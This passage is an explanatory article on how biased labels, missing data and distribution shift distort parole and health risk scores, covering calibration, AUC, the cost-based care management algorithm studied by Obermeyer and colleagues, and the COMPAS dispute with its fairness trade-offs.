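# Biased and Incomplete Data, and Missing Context, in Parole and Health Risk Scores

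## How a risk score is made and how its data can misrepresent people

A risk score is a number, or a category such as low, medium or high, that estimates a person's chance of a future event. Parole boards use risk scores to judge whether a prisoner is likely to offend after release. Hospitals use them to identify patients who may deteriorate, die or need readmission. In the United States, 71% of hospitals reported using predictive AI in their electronic health records in 2024, up from 66% in 2023, according to ONC, the federal office for health information technology.

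Every parole or health risk score applies a pattern from past cases with known outcomes to a new person who resembles those cases in a few recorded respects. The National Institute of Corrections, a US agency that advises prisons and parole authorities, says that a tool works for people with the same characteristics as those on whom its developers validated it, and that its conclusions concern groups, whereas a parole board decides about an individual. A score can misrepresent someone when the past cases differ from the person being assessed, or when the records of those cases are wrong.

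### From past cases to a decision

In an invented example, developers build a risk score for a parole board. They first collect training data, the past cases from which they will estimate the model. These cases are 5,000 people who left one state's prisons ten years ago. The developers choose two inputs, the recorded facts that the model uses: age at release and number of previous convictions. They also choose a label, the recorded outcome that the model is to predict, which in this example is a new conviction within two years.

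Next they estimate the weight of each input. A common method is logistic regression, which adds up the weighted inputs and converts the sum into a probability. Suppose the result is:

z = 0.2 + 0.3 × (previous convictions) − 0.05 × (age in years)

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The three numbers in the first line are chosen to make the outcomes in the training data as probable as possible. A man of 30 with three previous convictions has z = 0.2 + 0.9 − 1.5 = −0.4, which gives a probability of 40%. A man of 54 with one previous conviction has z = −2.2, or 10%. Each further conviction multiplies everyone's odds (the chance of the event divided by the chance of no event) by about 1.35, regardless of the circumstances of the conviction. Newer machine-learning models replace the simple sum with a more flexible calculation, but the other steps are the same.

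The developers then set a threshold, the probability at or above which a person counts as high risk. This choice should depend on how bad each kind of mistake is. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. Clinicians often use a threshold of 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessarily extensive operations for each one on a woman who has cancer. By the same arithmetic, a parole threshold of 30% implies that failing to flag someone who reoffends is a little over twice as bad as flagging someone who does not.

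Finally, an official decides how to act on the score. Wang (2025) surveyed state statutes and found that most US parole boards must consider fixed facts such as the nature of the crime or the result of a risk assessment. They need not follow the result. The Prison Policy Initiative (2025), the advocacy group that published Wang's survey, complains that boards often keep people in prison when the tools recommend release.

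### Ranking people correctly and getting the probabilities right

The table shows 100 invented people whom the model sorted into four groups. The local scores come from a model fitted to people like these. The imported scores come from a model with the same inputs, fitted in a place where half of released people had a new conviction.

| People | Local score | Imported score | New conviction | No new conviction |
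|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5% | 17% | 2 | 38 |
| 30 | 10% | 31% | 3 | 27 |
| 20 | 40% | 73% | 8 | 12 |
| 10 | 70% | 90% | 7 | 3 |
| 100 | | | 20 | 80 |

The base rate is the share of a group that has the outcome, here 20%. Scores are calibrated when predicted rates match actual rates. The local scores are calibrated; for example, of the 20 people who scored 40%, eight had a new conviction. The imported model scores those same 20 people at 73%, and across the whole table it predicts about 40 new convictions, when there were 20.

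AUC measures how well a model ranks people. It is the chance that a random person with the outcome scores higher than a random person without it, counting ties as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The table contains 20 × 80 = 1,600 pairs of one person with a new conviction and one without. The person with the new conviction scores higher in 1,173 pairs, and the two scores tie in 274, so the AUC is (1,173 + 137) / 1,600, or 0.82. Both models have this AUC because they put the four groups in the same order, even though one model gives every person too high a probability.

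At a threshold of 30%, the difference becomes serious. The local model flags 30 people as high risk, 15 of whom had no new conviction. Its false positive rate, the share of people without the outcome whom it flags, is 15 out of 80, or 19%. (The share of flagged people who had no new conviction is a different figure, 15 out of 30.) The imported model flags 60 people, and its false positive rate is 42 out of 80, or just over half.

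Real scores can also rank patients well while misstating their risk. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, describe a test of two British models of heart disease risk on 2 million patients. The AUCs were almost equal, 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham. But at the usual threshold of 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, while NICE Framingham would select 206 because it overestimated risk. ADNEX, a cancer risk model, underestimated risk when researchers tested it on 894 women. Its AUC was an excellent 0.91, but there were 23% more cancers than it had predicted. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, even though no woman would then qualify for extensive surgery. Published evaluations nevertheless report calibration far less often than AUC.

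### How the data can go wrong

Calibration and AUC both compare scores with recorded outcomes, so neither can reveal a fault in the records. In *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, Suresh and Guttag (2019) object to the phrase "biased data" because it obscures the process that produced the data. They divide that process into steps and name seven sources of harm: historical, representation, measurement, aggregation, learning, evaluation and deployment bias. These categories overlap, and the data problems in parole and health scores can be reduced to five.

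The central problem in measurement bias is that the label may measure the wrong thing. Nobody can record "crime" or "illness" directly, so developers use a proxy label, which stands in for it. The court tool COMPAS relies on arrests, and one widely used American algorithm for choosing patients for extra care relied on health spending. A proxy does the most damage when the gap between it and what it stands for differs between groups. Suresh and Guttag give the example of factories in which managers watch one site more closely and so count more mistakes there. Similarly, if 20% of people in each of two districts reoffend, but the police catch half of the offenders in one and a quarter in the other, the recorded rates will be 10% and 5%. A model trained on those records will reproduce the difference, and checking its calibration against the same records won't reveal the error.

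Outcomes may also be missing because of earlier decisions. A parole board can't learn what the people it kept in prison would have done if released. Statisticians use the term "selective labels" for outcomes that are known only for people who received a certain earlier decision. Hospital data also have this problem. In one of the datasets in *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026), an outcome is known only if a clinician ordered the relevant laboratory test, so the data reflect each hospital's testing habits as well as its patients' health.

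Some people are missing from the data or poorly recorded in it. This is called representation bias, and careful sampling does not always prevent it. If pregnant women make up 5% of the adults in a medical dataset, even a perfectly drawn sample will contain few of them, and the model's estimates for them will be less reliable. If doctors miss a condition more often in one group, people in that group will appear healthier in the data than they are.

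A fourth problem is context mismatch, which occurs when a score is wrong or misleading because the setting where it is used differs from the one its data came from. Data that represent Boston may not represent Indianapolis, or Boston thirty years later. Researchers developed OxRec, a tool for predicting reoffending, using data on Swedish prisoners, so its scores may be wrong or misleading in other countries that adopt it.

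Lastly, the formula may leave out the decisive fact. The man of 30 with three convictions scores 40% even if a stroke has since left him unable to walk. Suresh and Guttag describe a subtler version of this problem, aggregation bias, in which one formula is used for groups for whom the same input means different things. An earlier version of their paper, *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (2019), gives the example of HbA1c, a blood measure that doctors use to diagnose and monitor diabetes. HbA1c levels appear to differ across ethnic groups and between the sexes.

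Most of the remaining categories of bias arise outside the data. Historical bias occurs when accurate records reflect patterns in the world that people do not want to continue. Learning bias comes from the choice of what the model optimises, and evaluation bias comes from testing it on cases that do not represent the people it will serve. Deployment bias occurs when people use a model for a purpose its developers did not intend, as when judges consult a reoffending score to decide sentence length.

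### Three kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is a more exact statistical counterpart to context mismatch. It is a change between training and use in who the people are, how often the outcome occurs, or how the inputs relate to the outcome. X stands for the inputs, Y for the outcome, and P(Y|X) for the probability of the outcome given the inputs. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) gives the standard definitions, which date from a 2012 attempt to make the field's terms consistent.

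In a shift in inputs, or covariate shift, the mix of people, P(X), changes, but the chance of the outcome for people with given traits, P(Y|X), does not. For example, the prison population may grow older while a man of 54 with one conviction still has a 10% chance of another. A model that has captured the true relation between traits and outcome remains valid, but one that is too simple may fit only the range where most of its training cases lay and fail elsewhere. In *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*, Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021) trained models on 90,000 participants in UK Biobank, a large health study, to predict who smoked. Even a flexible model made worse predictions for older people when the training sample was young.

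In a shift in base rate, or prior probability shift, P(Y) changes while P(X|Y) stays the same. The outcome becomes more or less common, but the people who have it look as they did before. This happened to the imported model in the table. Its training data had a base rate of 50%, which is odds of 1, while the local rate is 20%, which is odds of 0.25. Every imported score therefore has odds four times too high. Dividing the odds by four turns 73% back into 40% and corrects the other three scores too. As Dockès and colleagues note, this correction doesn't require a new model, though it does require knowing the local base rate.

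The third kind, concept shift, is a change in P(Y|X), the relation between inputs and outcome. (A shift in base rate also changes P(Y|X), but it multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor.) In medicine, according to *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026), concept shift can come from differences between centres in standards of care, in how closely doctors follow patients up, or in unmeasured biological factors. It is the hardest of the three to repair because some people's scores may be too high and others' too low, and telling which requires outcomes from the new setting.

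Data can shift even when the people it describes do not change. In *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts*, Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025) studied twelve years of records from a Boston hospital. During that period, American hospitals switched from a system of about 13,000 diagnosis codes to one of about 68,000. The researchers grouped the codes into broad chapters to reduce the effect of the switch. They then trained a separate model on each year's admissions to predict death in hospital, and tested each model on every year. The data still fell into two blocks, before and after the switch, and models trained on one side of it performed worse on the other.

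### Why a large dataset does not cure a systematic error

More cases reduce random error. If the true reoffending rate is 20%, an estimate from 100 randomly chosen people will usually fall within 8 percentage points of it, and an estimate from a million within 0.08. But if reoffending is measured by convictions, and the courts convict only half of those who reoffend, the estimate from a million people will be very close to 10%.

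A large survey can be badly wrong if its respondents don't represent the population. In *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues examined a survey of Facebook users with about 250,000 responses a week. In May 2021, its estimate of COVID-19 vaccination in the United States was 17 percentage points above the official count, with a margin of error too small to see on a graph. A panel of about 1,000 people, whom the polling firm Ipsos had recruited by random sampling of postal addresses, came much closer to the official count.

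The researchers use an identity that splits the error of an unweighted survey average into three factors:

error = r × √((N − n)/n) × σ

Here N is the population, n is the number of respondents, σ is the spread of the answers (about 0.5 for a yes-or-no question that divides people evenly), and r is the correlation between a person's answer and whether the survey recorded it. With roughly 255 million adults and 250,000 responses, the square root is about 32, so a correlation of just over 0.01 produces an error of 17 points. A simple random sample has a typical error of 0.5/√n, so a random sample of about nine people would have about the same error as these 250,000 responses.

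The survey's researchers replied in *Big data, big problems* (2021) that r is of limited use for judging a survey, because it can rise without any change in how people enter the sample and because the framework leaves out errors other than sampling bias. They agreed that large, biased datasets call for caution, but argued that users should look at trends and comparisons rather than single estimates. This defence is only partly convincing, because Bradley and colleagues found that the error grew from a few points in January to 17 in May, which means the trend was wrong too.

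Whether more data will help therefore depends on what is wrong with the existing data. Suresh and Guttag imagine a researcher whose model misses heart attacks in women because the training data contain few such cases. When she adds more, the model improves. Her colleague has a hiring model that rates women as less suitable, and he also collects more examples of women. His model doesn't improve, because it is trained to predict human assessors' ratings, and assessors rated the new examples in the same way.

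## Health spending used as a measure of illness

American hospitals and insurers have used a commercial risk score to find patients with complex health needs, although its developer trained it to predict how much their care would cost. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. The researchers had the score's inputs, its outputs, the outcome it was trained to predict and the patients' health records, a combination that outside researchers rarely get.

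### How the score selected patients

Health systems used the score to select patients for "high-risk care management" programmes, which provide dedicated nurses, extra primary care appointments and help coordinating treatment. These programmes are expensive, so places are scarce. By industry estimates, tools of this type score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

The model's inputs came from one year of a patient's insurance claims: age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medications and detailed costs. It did not use race. It was trained to predict the patient's total medical spending in the following year. The hospital in the study automatically identified patients for enrolment if they scored above the 97th percentile. If a patient scored above the 55th percentile, the primary care doctor received background information and a prompt to consider enrolment.

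Health systems can't observe in advance how much a patient would gain from such a programme, so they assume that the people with the greatest needs will gain the most. *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) explains that many models then equate the greatest needs with the greatest costs. This makes the task much easier because insurers record every payment, but it ignores that two equally ill people may have different access to care.

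### Equal scores, unequal illness

The study covered primary care patients from 2013 to 2015, of whom 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as White. All were insured, 71% through commercial plans and the rest through Medicare, the federal programme mainly for people aged 65 and over.

The researchers first counted each patient's active chronic conditions, such as hypertension or diabetes. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had 4.8 conditions on average, 26% more than the 3.8 among White patients. Because a count is a poor measure of severity, the researchers also compared test results. At equal scores, Black patients had more severe hypertension, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, which by the researchers' calculation implies a 7.6% difference in mortality. Their HbA1c was 0.6 percentage points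 higher, which implies a 30% difference in mortality. Ethnic differences in HbA1c itself may inflate the second figure, but Black patients also had worse results on the other tests.

### Why an accurate forecast of cost misjudged illness

The model predicted health spending well, and its calibration against spending was nearly equal for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*, a commentary from September 2026, argues that the model would therefore have passed a conventional validity check.

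The error arose because patients with equal spending were not equally ill. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients. When Obermeyer and colleagues also held the specific illnesses constant, the gap was still $1,144. Simple averages obscure this gap because Black patients in the sample had 58% more chronic conditions than White patients. Their average costs were therefore higher, at $8,442 a year compared with $7,540, but only by 12%.

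Suppose one group of patients generates $1,000 of spending per chronic condition and another generates $750, and a programme admits anyone with a predicted cost of at least $4,000. Even if every cost prediction is exactly right, a patient in the first group qualifies with four conditions, while a patient in the second needs six, because five conditions cost only $3,750.

Leaving race out of the inputs does not prevent this, because last year's bills, procedures and prescriptions already indicate which patients have less spent on them. If the model in the example used only the number of conditions, and the groups were the same size and equally ill, it would predict $875 per condition for everyone, and both groups would qualify at five conditions. Past spending lets the model distinguish between them. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) revisits the same case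 and similarly finds that when developers have only a proxy label, dropping some inputs can make a score both more accurate and more equitable.

Adding race doesn't repair a faulty label either. If the model in the example knew each patient's group, it would predict costs perfectly, but the cut-offs would stay at four and six. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) shows the same problem with real data, using a model that predicted whether a doctor had diagnosed diabetes from age, body mass index and race or ethnicity. Compared with a better label, which also counted people whose blood tests showed diabetes, the model's scores were too low for every group, especially for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. In their *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, quoted in *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021), Obermeyer and co-workers advise developers to worry more about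 the variable a model predicts than about the variables it uses.

The 2019 study could not settle why hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients than on white patients with the same illnesses, but it drew on earlier research to suggest two possible explanations. Poverty can keep even insured patients from getting care, because they live far from a clinic, lack transport, or can't get away from work or children for appointments. Race may also affect care directly, through discrimination or mistrust. In one trial, Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to a white doctor. Black patients also had lower costs for inpatient surgery and specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis, which would be consistent with late treatment.

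### How many patients the score passed over

To measure the effect on selection, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated swapping the White patient just above the cut-off with the Black patient just below it whenever the White patient had fewer chronic conditions. They repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. With the cut-off at the 97th percentile, the swaps raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

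The second figure is better read as a measure of the gap than as a forecast of what a corrected model would achieve. The swaps used the conditions patients turned out to have in the year the score was meant to predict, and no model has that information in advance.

Doctors reviewed everyone who scored above the 55th percentile and could have corrected for the score's error, but they did so very little. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random from among those with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance. If the programme had chosen the patients with the worst predicted health at each level of the score, 26.9% would have been Black.

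### Changing the label

The researchers then trained three new models on two thirds of the patients and tested them on the remaining third. They changed only the label between models, using the same method and again leaving out race. "Avoidable costs" are those from emergency visits and hospital stays. The table shows how much of the whole test group's spending and illness the 3% of patients scored highest by each model accounted for, and how many of those patients were Black.

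| Label | Share of total costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Using chronic conditions instead of total costs as the measure of illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the selected group. The new group accounted for less of the total spending but almost as much of the avoidable spending, which a care programme might prevent.

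The researchers contacted the developer, which repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering 3.7 million commercially insured patients, and confirmed the result. At equal scores, Black patients in this data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The researchers and the company then rebuilt the model together, keeping the same patients, inputs and training process. They changed only the label, which is the outcome the model is trained to predict, from future cost to an index that combined predictions of health and of cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions, which is strong evidence that the original label caused most of the error.

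The number of recorded conditions is also a proxy label. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* notes that Black patients tend to visit primary care doctors less often than White patients with the same health-related attributes, so they have fewer chances to be diagnosed. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) points out that diagnosis codes exist mainly for billing and may misclassify disease. If more of Black patients' illnesses go undiagnosed than White patients', the 2019 study understated the gap, and a model trained on diagnoses will retain some of that gap.

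A hospital may not need a large dataset to compare possible labels. In 2025, *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reanalyzed the data on this case using a method called AEquity, which examines how readily a model can learn the outcome in each group. A sample of 1,024 patients, balanced by race and making up 3% of the available data, was enough to identify the least biased of the three labels in the table.

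### When cost is the right thing to predict

Developers can reply that they sometimes need to know cost. Obermeyer and colleagues themselves call the company's choice to predict cost reasonable, because care management is partly meant to save money. The choice was also standard in the industry. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms, it judged them by how accurately they predicted cost.

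This defence is weaker than it looks for care management, because savings depend on which costs a programme can prevent, and a patient whose expensive treatment is unavoidable offers no savings. Evidence cited in the 2019 study suggests that these programmes do not reduce overall spending, because they mainly prevent acute crises while increasing spending on primary care and help at home. Even a hospital that cared only about money would therefore do better to predict avoidable costs.

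Using cost is much easier to defend when the score sets payments to insurers. Medicare pays private plans for each member they cover, and adjusts the payment using a score called HCC (hierarchical condition category), which predicts cost from age, sex and diagnoses. An average person scores 1.0, and in 2024 Medicare multiplied the score by a base of $12,963, before regional and quality adjustments. Medicare aims to pay plans roughly what their members will cost, so that the plans have no reason to avoid people who are ill. It could not use a count of illnesses for this without converting the count into dollars.

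Predicting cost more accurately can still put people who get too little care at a disadvantage. Shenfeld, Warrenburg and colleagues (2026), in *A Machine Learning Model to Improve Risk Adjustment Accuracy in Medicare*, used claims from 4.2 million people to build and test a model called Franklin, with the same three inputs as HCC. Franklin ranked people by cost much more accurately, with a correlation of 0.61 between predicted and actual rankings, compared with 0.41 for HCC. It also placed more Black members in the lowest tenth of predicted costs (15.8%, compared with 10.1% under HCC) and more Hispanic members (22.9%, compared with 12.2%). If Medicare adopted such a model without other changes, plans would probably receive less money for many of these members. The forecasts may well be correct, but if spending is low because people can't get care, paying plans less for them could help keep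 it low. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that a poorly designed payment system can reinforce under-treatment, and say that the effects on equity need further study.

### Cost-based scores since 2019

At a February 2024 hearing, recorded in the Senate Finance Committee's *Artificial Intelligence and Health Care*, Obermeyer said it was unclear whether the company was selling the version he had helped to rebuild or the original. He said that other companies, government programmes and academic groups had used similar scores, and that none of the companies had publicly disavowed them. He believed that cost-predicting scores were still in use for the same purpose, and had seen no evidence to the contrary. The committee's chairman, Senator Ron Wyden, suggested that they still affected 100 million patients, a figure he reached by roughly reducing a 2019 estimate of 150 million. Obermeyer did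 not confirm it. He asked that developers say exactly what their algorithms predict, so that nobody could market a forecast of cost as a forecast of need.

More recent evidence comes from Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. In January 2024, *Prediction of non emergent acute care utilization and cost* described Medicaid outreach as typically based on models trained to predict high costs. In April 2026, *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization* reported that care management programmes typically target 3% to 5% of Medicaid enrollees, usually with scores that predict future cost or future emergency and hospital use. These statements describe common practice and are not audits of particular products, but they suggest that selection by cost is still routine.

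In the 2019 study, Black patients made fewer outpatient visits than White patients (4.3 a year against 4.9) but almost twice as many emergency visits (0.35 against 0.19). A score that predicts emergency use would therefore tend to rank Black patients higher than a score that predicts total spending would, though some of the emergency use it predicted would result from poor access to ordinary care.

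## Arrest records used as a measure of crime

Risk scores for reoffending rely on what police, courts and prisons record about people after release, just as the care management score relied on spending. Each record depends on what an official did as well as what the person did.

### What a recidivism label records

Developers usually choose a new arrest, a new conviction or a return to prison as the label. An arrest label misses offenders whom the police never identify and includes some people who did nothing. A conviction label excludes many people who were wrongly arrested, but also guilty people whose cases prosecutors dropped. A return-to-prison label can include people who committed no new crime, because parole authorities can send someone back for a technical violation, which means breaking a condition of release such as a curfew. Strict supervision will therefore produce more "recidivists"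 than lenient supervision of the same people.

Undetected crime leaves the largest gap in arrest records. Mayson (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out*, cites FBI figures showing that in 2017 US police made arrests for 45.6% of the violent offences and 17.6% of the property offences they knew about. Victims reported only about two in five violent crimes to the police in 2019, according to a national survey cited by Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*. These figures cover somewhat different offences, but together they suggest that fewer than one in five violent crimes leads to an arrest.

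Gaps of this size do more harm when they are not the same for everyone, as is the case for drug offences. Black and White Americans use marijuana at about the same rate, but as Mayson notes, police have arrested Black people for it much more often. Justice Department investigations in Ferguson, Baltimore and New Orleans also found racial disparities in arrests that crime rates alone could not explain. If the label is "any arrest", a Black person may be more likely to count as a recidivist than a White person who is equally likely to break the law.

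### Race and the chance of arrest for violent crime

Many researchers therefore prefer to test scores against arrests for violence, where police have less discretion. They also point out that the racial mix of violent offenders, as victims describe them, roughly matches that of people arrested for violence.

Fogliato and colleagues examined this assumption using about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Each incident had one victim and one offender, both of whom police had listed as Black or White. Because the records included the offender's race whether or not an arrest followed, the researchers could calculate how often each group's offences ended in arrest.

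| Offence | White offenders arrested | Black offenders arrested |
|---|---|---|
| Murder and non-negligent manslaughter | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |

In these totals, Black offenders were no more likely than White offenders to be arrested for any of the five offences, and they were considerably less likely to be arrested for robbery and assault. This is compatible with Mayson's calculation that the Black arrest rate for robbery in 2017 was about seven times the White rate, because her figure is per head of population, while the table gives arrests per known offence.

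Much of the gap in arrest rates between Black and White offenders comes from where the offences happened. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest, and 89% of the offenders were Black. In Nashville and its surroundings, 54% led to an arrest, and 57% of the offenders were Black. Within each area, police arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates, but combining the two areas produces a gap of 15 percentage points. Detroit had the same effect on Michigan's figures. Across the 16 states, the average gap for simple assault was 6 points within a state and 13 points when offenders from all the states were pooled.

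The researchers offer two explanations for the low arrest rates in places with more Black offenders. Police may put less effort into crimes with Black victims, or residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. Differences in how agencies record crime could also contribute, and the data cannot show which explanation is correct. The researchers also could not isolate an effect of race by holding other facts about the incident constant. In their statistical model, the association between race and arrest was small for assault, and it changed direction depending on which incidents they included. For simple assaults on Black victims, for example, White offenders appeared less likely to be arrested.

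The study is also limited because it covers only crimes known to the police, counts most Hispanic people as White, and leaves out drug offences, where the evidence of excess arrests of Black people is strongest. But it undermines the idea that an arrest for violence is a neutral measure of violence.

A tool trained on arrests from all of Tennessee would tend to underestimate the risk posed by the kinds of people who are common in Memphis, because someone who commits a simple assault there is half as likely to be arrested for it as someone who commits one in Nashville. Most offenders in Memphis are Black, so this particular error would lower Black people's scores. A tool trained on arrests may also make sex offenders look safer than they are, because only about a quarter of rapes known to the police lead to an arrest. Correcting the outcome that the tool is trained to predict would not remove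 all of the error, because previous arrests are usually among the inputs.

### The dispute over COMPAS

The best-known argument about such a score is over COMPAS, a commercial tool that courts use before trial and at sentencing. Wisconsin's highest court approved its use at sentencing in the Loomis case. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), an investigation for the news organisation ProPublica, reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants.

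The reporters studied Broward County, Florida, which used COMPAS mainly to decide whom to release before trial. The tool scores people from 1 to 10. Northpointe, the company that sold it, called scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that the reporters obtained the scores from 2013 and 2014 through a public records request and matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth. They checked 400 matches and found errors in 3.75% of them. They counted medium and high scores as "higher risk".

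The reporters counted a new arrest within two years as recidivism. They left out traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date, but included misdemeanours such as driving with an expired licence. Of the people COMPAS rated as higher risk, 61% had a new arrest of some kind. Of those it predicted would commit a violent crime, only 20% were later charged with one.

The racial comparison covered 3,696 Black and 2,454 White defendants. Among those with no new arrest, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of White defendants as higher risk. Among those with a new arrest, it had rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of White defendants as low risk.

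Northpointe replied that the scores were equally predictive for both races, because similar shares of the Black and White defendants whom COMPAS had rated as higher risk were arrested again. In ProPublica's own data, the shares were 63% for Black defendants and 59% for White defendants. ProPublica accepted that the figure was about 60% for both groups, but objected that the remaining 40% of predictions were wrong in different ways for Black and White people.

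In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, Barenstein (2019) found a mistake in the data both sides used. ProPublica's criminal records ended on 1 April 2016, so it could follow people for two years only if they had received their scores by 1 April 2014. It correctly dropped people scored after 1 April 2014 who had no new arrest, but it kept the 998 who did. The mistake raised the two-year recidivism rate from 36.2% to 45.1%.

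| | Black, original | Black, corrected | White, original | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New arrest within two years | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| Rated higher risk, among those with no new arrest | 45% | 45% | 23% | 23% |
| Rated low risk, among those with a new arrest | 28% | 28% | 48% | 49% |
| New arrest, among those rated higher risk | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |

ProPublica's central finding still holds after the correction. The false alarm rates do not change, because they depend only on people with no new arrest, and all 998 wrongly included people had a new arrest. The rates of missed recidivists hardly change, because the wrongly included people had much the same mix of scores as the others who had a new arrest. The correction does weaken the evidence that COMPAS predicted well for anyone. Overall, 52% of the people it rated as higher risk had a new arrest, not 61%. Barenstein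 notes that Northpointe used the same faulty dataset in its rebuttal without noticing the problem.

### Why both sides could be right

Northpointe relied on the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged people who have the outcome. ProPublica relied on the false positive rate (FPR) and the false negative rate (FNR), the share of people with the outcome whom the score fails to flag. An equation connects all three to the base rate, p.

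Take N people. The number who have the outcome is pN, and the score correctly flags (1 − FNR) × pN of them. If a share PPV of all flags are correct, there must be (1 − PPV)/PPV false flags for every correct one. Dividing the false flags by the (1 − p)N people without the outcome gives:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a score has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.3 in two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group, 500 people have a new arrest. The score flags 350 of them and, because its PPV is 0.6, also flags 233 people who have no new arrest. Its FPR is 233 out of 500, or 47%. In the second group, 400 people have a new arrest. The score flags 280 of them and 187 people who have no new arrest, so its FPR is 187 out of 600, or 31%. The FPRs differ even though nobody has treated the two groups differently, because the higher base rate in the first group leads to more false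 flags among fewer people without a new arrest.

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) derived this equation and applied it to Broward County. If base rates differ, a score that makes mistakes cannot have the same PPV, FPR and FNR in both groups. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved a similar result for scores that are not reduced to a yes or no. Such a score generally cannot meet three conditions at once: it is calibrated in both groups, people who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups, and people who do not have the outcome also get the same average score in both groups.

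Differences in base rates account for most of the gap that ProPublica found between the false positive rates of Black defendants (45%) and White defendants (23%). If White defendants had the same positive predictive value and false negative rate as Black defendants, but kept their own base rate of 39%, their false positive rate would be 27% according to the equation.

So the gap in false positives does not by itself show that COMPAS scored equally risky people differently, but it can still lead to unequal punishment. Chouldechova considers a court that gives a longer penalty to everyone who scores above a threshold. If the penalty were one year in jail above the threshold and none below it, Black defendants with no new arrest would serve on average about two and a half months more than White defendants with no new arrest.

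To lower the false positive rate of Black defendants to that of White defendants while keeping positive predictive value equal, the county would have to let the false negative rate of Black defendants rise from 28% to about 70%. Chouldechova suggests it may sometimes be better to give up equal positive predictive value, for example by setting a different threshold for each group. With separate thresholds, a person's race would help determine whether a given score counted as high risk, which many people would consider unfair in itself.

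ProPublica estimated that 47.5% of women whom COMPAS rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men. The same rating therefore meant a lower risk for a woman than for a man, and a difference in base rates between the sexes does not justify that. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but Broward County did not use it.

### Why neither measure detects a biased label

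PPV, FPR, FNR, calibration and AUC all measure how well a score matches recorded outcomes. If those records misrepresent crime, a score can pass every test that Northpointe and ProPublica proposed and still predict crime inaccurately.

Two hypothetical districts have 1,000 released prisoners each. In the closely policed district, 300 reoffend and the police catch all of them. In the other, 400 reoffend and the police catch 300. The recorded base rate is 30% in both. The score flags 350 people in each district, including 70% of those who reoffend, caught or not.

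| | Closely policed district | Other district |
|---|---|---|
| PPV, measured by arrests | 60% | 60% |
| FNR, measured by arrests | 30% | 30% |
| FPR, measured by arrests | 20% | 20% |
| PPV, measured by actual offending | 60% | 80% |
| FPR, measured by actual offending | 20% | 12% |

Among people who do not reoffend, the score flags 140 out of 700 (20%) in the closely policed district and 70 out of 600 (about 12%) in the other. An auditor who had only the arrest records could not discover this disparity, because the score's results are equal across the two districts when measured by arrests.

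Chouldechova acknowledges that the Broward County data may have the same defect, since some people with no new arrest must have reoffended without being caught. Fogliato and colleagues warn that if developers adjust a score to equalize its error rates on arrests, they may worsen its errors about actual offending.

### Whether biased data must produce a biased score

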